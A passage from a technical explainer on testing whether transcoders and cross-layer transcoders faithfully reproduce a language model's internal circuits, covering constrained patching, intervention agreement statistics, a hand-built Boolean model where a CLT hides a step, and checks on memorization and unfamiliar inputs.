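A first check that takes little compute is to compare the replacement's Jacobian with the original MLP's, one layer at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports the cosine similarity between these Jacobians for six transcoders on Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simple baseline that keeps a sparse set of the MLP's own neurons. Latents that closely resemble single neurons accounted for almost all of the transcoders' score, and the other latents reached only about 0.1 by themselves in most layers. This is discouraging because researchers train transcoders to find units that the neurons don't already provide.

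### Changing a latent and following the effects

Attribution graphs predict what should happen when a latent changes, and researchers can check these predictions in the host. Ameisen and colleagues do this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Choose a latent, or a group with similar roles, and change its activation, for example to zero or to the negative of its original value.
2. Work out how this changes the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, and hold the host's MLP outputs at the new values.
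3. Run the host's remaining layers normally, but keep the attention patterns from the unchanged run.
4. Compare the changes in later latents and in the output with the graph's predictions.

Holding the MLP outputs fixed avoids counting a latent's effect twice, which can happen with the simpler method of adding the latent's direction at every layer it writes to. Suppose a CLT latent writes 1 unit of a concept at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3, and the host's layer 3 writes its unit because it reads the one from layer 2. Adding both units then gives 3 instead of 2, because the host's layer 3 also responds to the unit added at layer 2.

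With attention fixed, a latent's direct effect on another latent follows almost automatically from the decoder and encoder directions. If a graph contains the chain A → B → C → output, suppressing A will therefore suppress B, so only the later effects, on C and the output, test whether the host model works as the graph suggests.

One experiment gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit but added 9 to itself. When they suppressed the latents for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would suggest 92. The model does seem to use separate paths, but the graph doesn't predict their effects exactly.

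Such case studies are a fairly lenient test. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents, chose the layer range with the largest effect, and often had to push latents well below zero to change the output. They therefore also made more systematic comparisons:

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| A latent's influence on the output in the graph, and the KL divergence after removing it | Influence was a better predictor than direct edges or activation size |
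| One latent's influence on another in the graph, and the effect of removing the first | Rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts |
| The effect of the same change on the local replacement model and the host, one layer later | Cosine similarity about 0.8, normalized squared error about 0.4 |
| The same, several layers later | Direction gradually gets worse; size can be completely wrong |

The rank correlation of 0.72 probably overstates how well graphs predict indirect effects, because some pairs of latents were so close that the nearly guaranteed direct effect dominated. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects.

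The third row compares the two models' complete internal states, so it is more demanding. Let $s$ be the length of the replacement's response divided by the length of the host's, and $\cos\theta$ their cosine similarity. The normalized squared error is

$$1 + s^2 - 2s\cos\theta.$$

With a cosine similarity of 0.8, responses of equal length give an error of 0.4, as in the table. If the replacement's response were three times as long as the model's, with the same cosine similarity, the error would be 5.2. A response of the wrong size can therefore produce a very large error even when its direction is partly right.

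One layer after the change, the cosine similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues report that predictions were reasonably good a few layers later and much worse many layers later. Larger CLTs predicted direction slightly less well than smaller ones, and size much less well. The researchers suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model doesn't recompute normalization. PLTs had similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it then grew slightly faster than in CLTs.

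If changing one latent has no effect, that isn't necessarily evidence against the dictionary. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), removing a single CLT latent usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 latents had an effect in Gemma-2-2B and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy among latents, so it makes sense to test changes to groups of latents as well.

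*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports an effect in the replacement that also occurred in the host model. Its transcoders approximate how fine-tuning for reasoning changed a model's MLP layers. About 5,600 latents, 2.4% of the total, were linked to hesitation words such as "wait". Removing them from the replacement cut response length by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same latents in the reasoning model itself also shortened responses but slightly reduced accuracy.

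Dictionaries trained on the model's output are most at risk of failing intervention tests, because a pure KL loss doesn't constrain the intermediate steps and jointly trained transcoders can compensate for each other's errors. The published agreement figures come from locally trained transcoders, so they don't show that a KL-trained set would agree as well. If the host model was fine-tuned, the intervention has to use the original weights. In a skip transcoder, changing latents doesn't test the skip connection.

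A dictionary is unsuitable for circuit tracing if suppressing a group of latents repeatedly moves later latents in the wrong direction, or if the graph predicts the effects no better than activation size does. A cosine similarity far below 0.6 one layer after the change would also be a bad sign, though Ameisen and colleagues' results come from one 18-layer model and don't establish a general threshold.

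### Goodfire's test on a partly known mechanism

Interventions are easier to interpret when researchers already know roughly what to expect. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied the same year-completion task as Dunefsky and colleagues, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

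Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes what a CLT finds on this task. The CLT had 49,152 latents per layer, an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%. The researchers built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the latents with the strongest effects on the ten most likely tokens. They then tried about 100 starting years and calculated how much each latent promoted each possible ending. Here are some of the latents they found:

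| When the latent contributes | What it promotes |
|---|---|
| For most starting years | Large numbers, especially above 60 |
| Starting years 6 to 14 | Numbers from about 10 to 30 |
| Starting year 11 only | Numbers around 11 |
| Starting years below 27 | Small numbers, including ones that are too small |
| Odd starting years | Even numbers |

These latents are relevant, but none compares two years in general. The first can promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. Goodfire notes that some of the narrow latents look more like entries in a lookup table than Hanna and colleagues' neurons do.

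This resembles Olah's memorizing latent, but it doesn't prove that the CLT is unfaithful. Selecting latents on a single prompt favors those that are specific to 11, and combining many prompts might reveal a cleaner mechanism. The researchers also measured each latent's direct contribution to the output but didn't change the latent in GPT-2. A useful next step would be to suppress the latent for 11 in GPT-2 and see whether the model gets worse only for that starting year.

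### How a CLT can hide a step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, removed the uncertainty about the right answer by setting a small model's weights by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first MLP layer computes

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1),$$

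$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1),$$

and the second combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is also 1. For $(1, -1, 1, 1)$, only $e$ is 1, so $i$ is 0. Each of these values has its own direction in the residual stream.

Lange and colleagues trained PLTs and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT in the second layer read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real model does. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used no latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer produced both the intermediate values and the final answer directly from the inputs, so the CLT replaced the model's two-step circuit with two one-step circuits.

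A simple lookup table shows why this pays. For any input $v$, a first-layer latent can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x - 3).$$

The product $v \cdot x$ is 4 when $x = v$ and at most 2 for any other input, so the latent is active only on $v$. It can write the correct values of $e$ to $h$ at the first layer and $i$ at the second. On four inputs all of these values are zero, so 12 latents are enough:

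| | Latents needed | Active on $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ | Average active over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same steps as the model | 5 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table | 12 | 1 | 0.75 |

The trained CLT learned a different shortcut with only eight latents, but the incentive is similar. Since the tanh penalty hardly rises when a latent writes to more layers, the single lookup latent adds only about $\lambda$ to the loss on this input, while the three latents it replaces add about $3\lambda$. The lookup table needs more latents in total, but the loss doesn't penalize the total number of latents.

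Breaking the connection between the layers reveals the missing step. On the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, setting $e$ to zero after the first layer makes the original model compute $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$. The CLT still gives $i = 1$, because its first-layer latent writes the answer directly.

Lange and colleagues recommend this kind of test for deciding whether several layers are reinforcing one concept or computing something new. The test needs care because breaking the connection can also weaken a chain of layers that only amplify the same concept. They also suggest comparing the directions the layers write to. If these are nearly at right angles, the later layer is probably computing a new feature.

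CLTs are most at risk of this failure because their latents, unlike PLT latents, can write to later layers. If breaking a connection changes the host's answer, and the intermediate value has its own direction, then a CLT graph with no latent for that value is misleading. A user who wants to know the model's steps should then reject the CLT for that behavior, even if its loss is very low.

PLTs and SAEs aren't guaranteed to find the right features either. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests SAEs on a model with known features in its MLP layers. The SAEs had 8,192 latents, the same as the number of true features, so they could have represented the features perfectly. But across several kinds and levels of sparsity, their average cosine similarity with the true output directions was only 0.365 to 0.469.

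### Evidence from real language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model, so the evidence for whether a replacement matches them is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small with similar set-ups. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. This pattern would be expected if the CLT moved later computations into early latents.

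The pattern is less extreme in Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs on Qwen3-8B. They connect the extra latents in the first few layers to Lange and colleagues' argument, but from layer 5 to layer 27, the number of latents correlates at 0.85 with how hard each layer is to reconstruct. A large number of early latents is therefore a reason to investigate a CLT but not enough to reject it.

Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts. With a CLT, nearly all of the direct contribution to the most likely token came from the first two layers, whereas with PLTs the contribution grew steadily with depth. The CLT and the PLTs came from different projects, so some of the difference may be due to how they were trained. A CLT that correctly merged repeated amplification into early latents would also shift contributions towards the early layers.

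The most informative example is a passage in the MIT software license, where Gemma-2-2B has memorized that "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The PLT graph contains latents that promote forms of "sell" and others that promote present-tense verbs in general. The general verb latents were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license.

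Lange and colleagues couldn't find a CLT counterpart to the verb latents. The CLT graph connects the answer mainly to latents in the first two layers, as if the model looked up the memorized text. The PLT graph instead suggests that the model uses its general knowledge of verbs and adds a correction for this license. The steering results favor the PLT account because they come from changes to the host model, but they don't show that the whole PLT graph is right. Lange and colleagues accept that some of the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the PLTs.

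Ameisen and colleagues noticed a similar problem with their prompt about Copenhagen. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't contain this interaction, so it is unfaithful if the host works that way.

### Objections and possible fixes

A reader of Lange and colleagues' online summary objected that a single layer can solve the Boolean task, so it may not matter that the CLT found a one-layer solution. Lange replied that the real model uses two steps, and that the point of a CLT is to show how the model solved the task. This is a good answer for circuit tracing, but the one-layer solution would be harmless to someone who only needs correct outputs.

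Another reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong answer, because he cares about faithfulness only if it affects predictions on new inputs. Lange agreed that this would be a useful test but didn't think it could define faithfulness. Two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly with different algorithms. A user who wants to monitor a model's reasoning needs the replacement to follow the model's steps, but one who wants to predict its behavior may not.

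Another criticism of the license example was that this particular CLT might just have missed one latent. Lange answered that the loss encourages CLTs to miss intermediate latents. The Boolean model supports this argument, but one missing latent in Gemma can't show how often CLTs miss them.

Lange and colleagues suggest basing the sparsity penalty on the sum of the lengths of the vectors a latent writes at each layer, instead of the length of the combined vector. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. This may be because the penalty's tanh levels off for the summed length too. Applying tanh to each layer separately would raise the penalty for a latent that writes length 1 to three layers from about $\lambda$ to about $3\lambda$, but it would also penalize CLTs for merging genuine amplification.

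They also suggest letting latents write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400. A CLT could still hide steps within those five layers, but a latent in the first layer could no longer write directly to the last. Lange and colleagues haven't tested either fix systematically.

### Inputs unlike the training data

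Researchers have done little to measure how these dictionaries behave on unfamiliar text. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a CLT with no error on its training distribution could have learned a different function from the host model and fail on other text. In one such failure, error nodes dominated the graph for their malware prompt with scrambled spelling. Zhuo and colleagues drew the validation text for both reconstruction and graph scores from the training distribution, so their results don't show how the dictionaries behave outside it.

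The Boolean lookup table shows what such a failure could look like. On the input $(1.5, -1.5, 0, 0)$, the original model computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$. Every latent in the lookup table has $v \cdot x \le 3$, so none is active and the table gives 0 for both values, even though it reconstructs all 16 training inputs perfectly. A transcoder that used the model's own steps would get both right. This calculation is for the invented lookup table, and Lange and colleagues' trained CLT might fail on different inputs.

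A practical version of this test uses the texts the user wants to study, such as jailbreak attempts, code or a language that was rare in the dictionary's training data. The user can compare the rise in cross-entropy, the KL divergence and the FVU on these texts with the values on ordinary text. Repeating the interventions on these texts is also worthwhile. Large error nodes reveal poor reconstruction, but a memorizing latent can reconstruct an activation well and still respond wrongly to an intervention.

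Memorization needs a separate check because the dictionary's training data may contain many repeated passages. The user can change one word in a well-known license or quotation and see whether the replacement's predictions change as the host's do. Removing duplicates from the training data should also reduce the incentive that Olah describes.

Unfamiliar inputs probably cause the most problems for transcoders trained together on the output and for host models fine-tuned to work with a dictionary. Both can rely on corrections for particular errors, and those errors may differ on new text. If a dictionary adds 0.10 to the loss on web text but 0.60 on the prompts a researcher wants to explain, the researcher shouldn't use it for those prompts. The same applies if the loss stays low but interventions that worked on ordinary text fail on the prompts.
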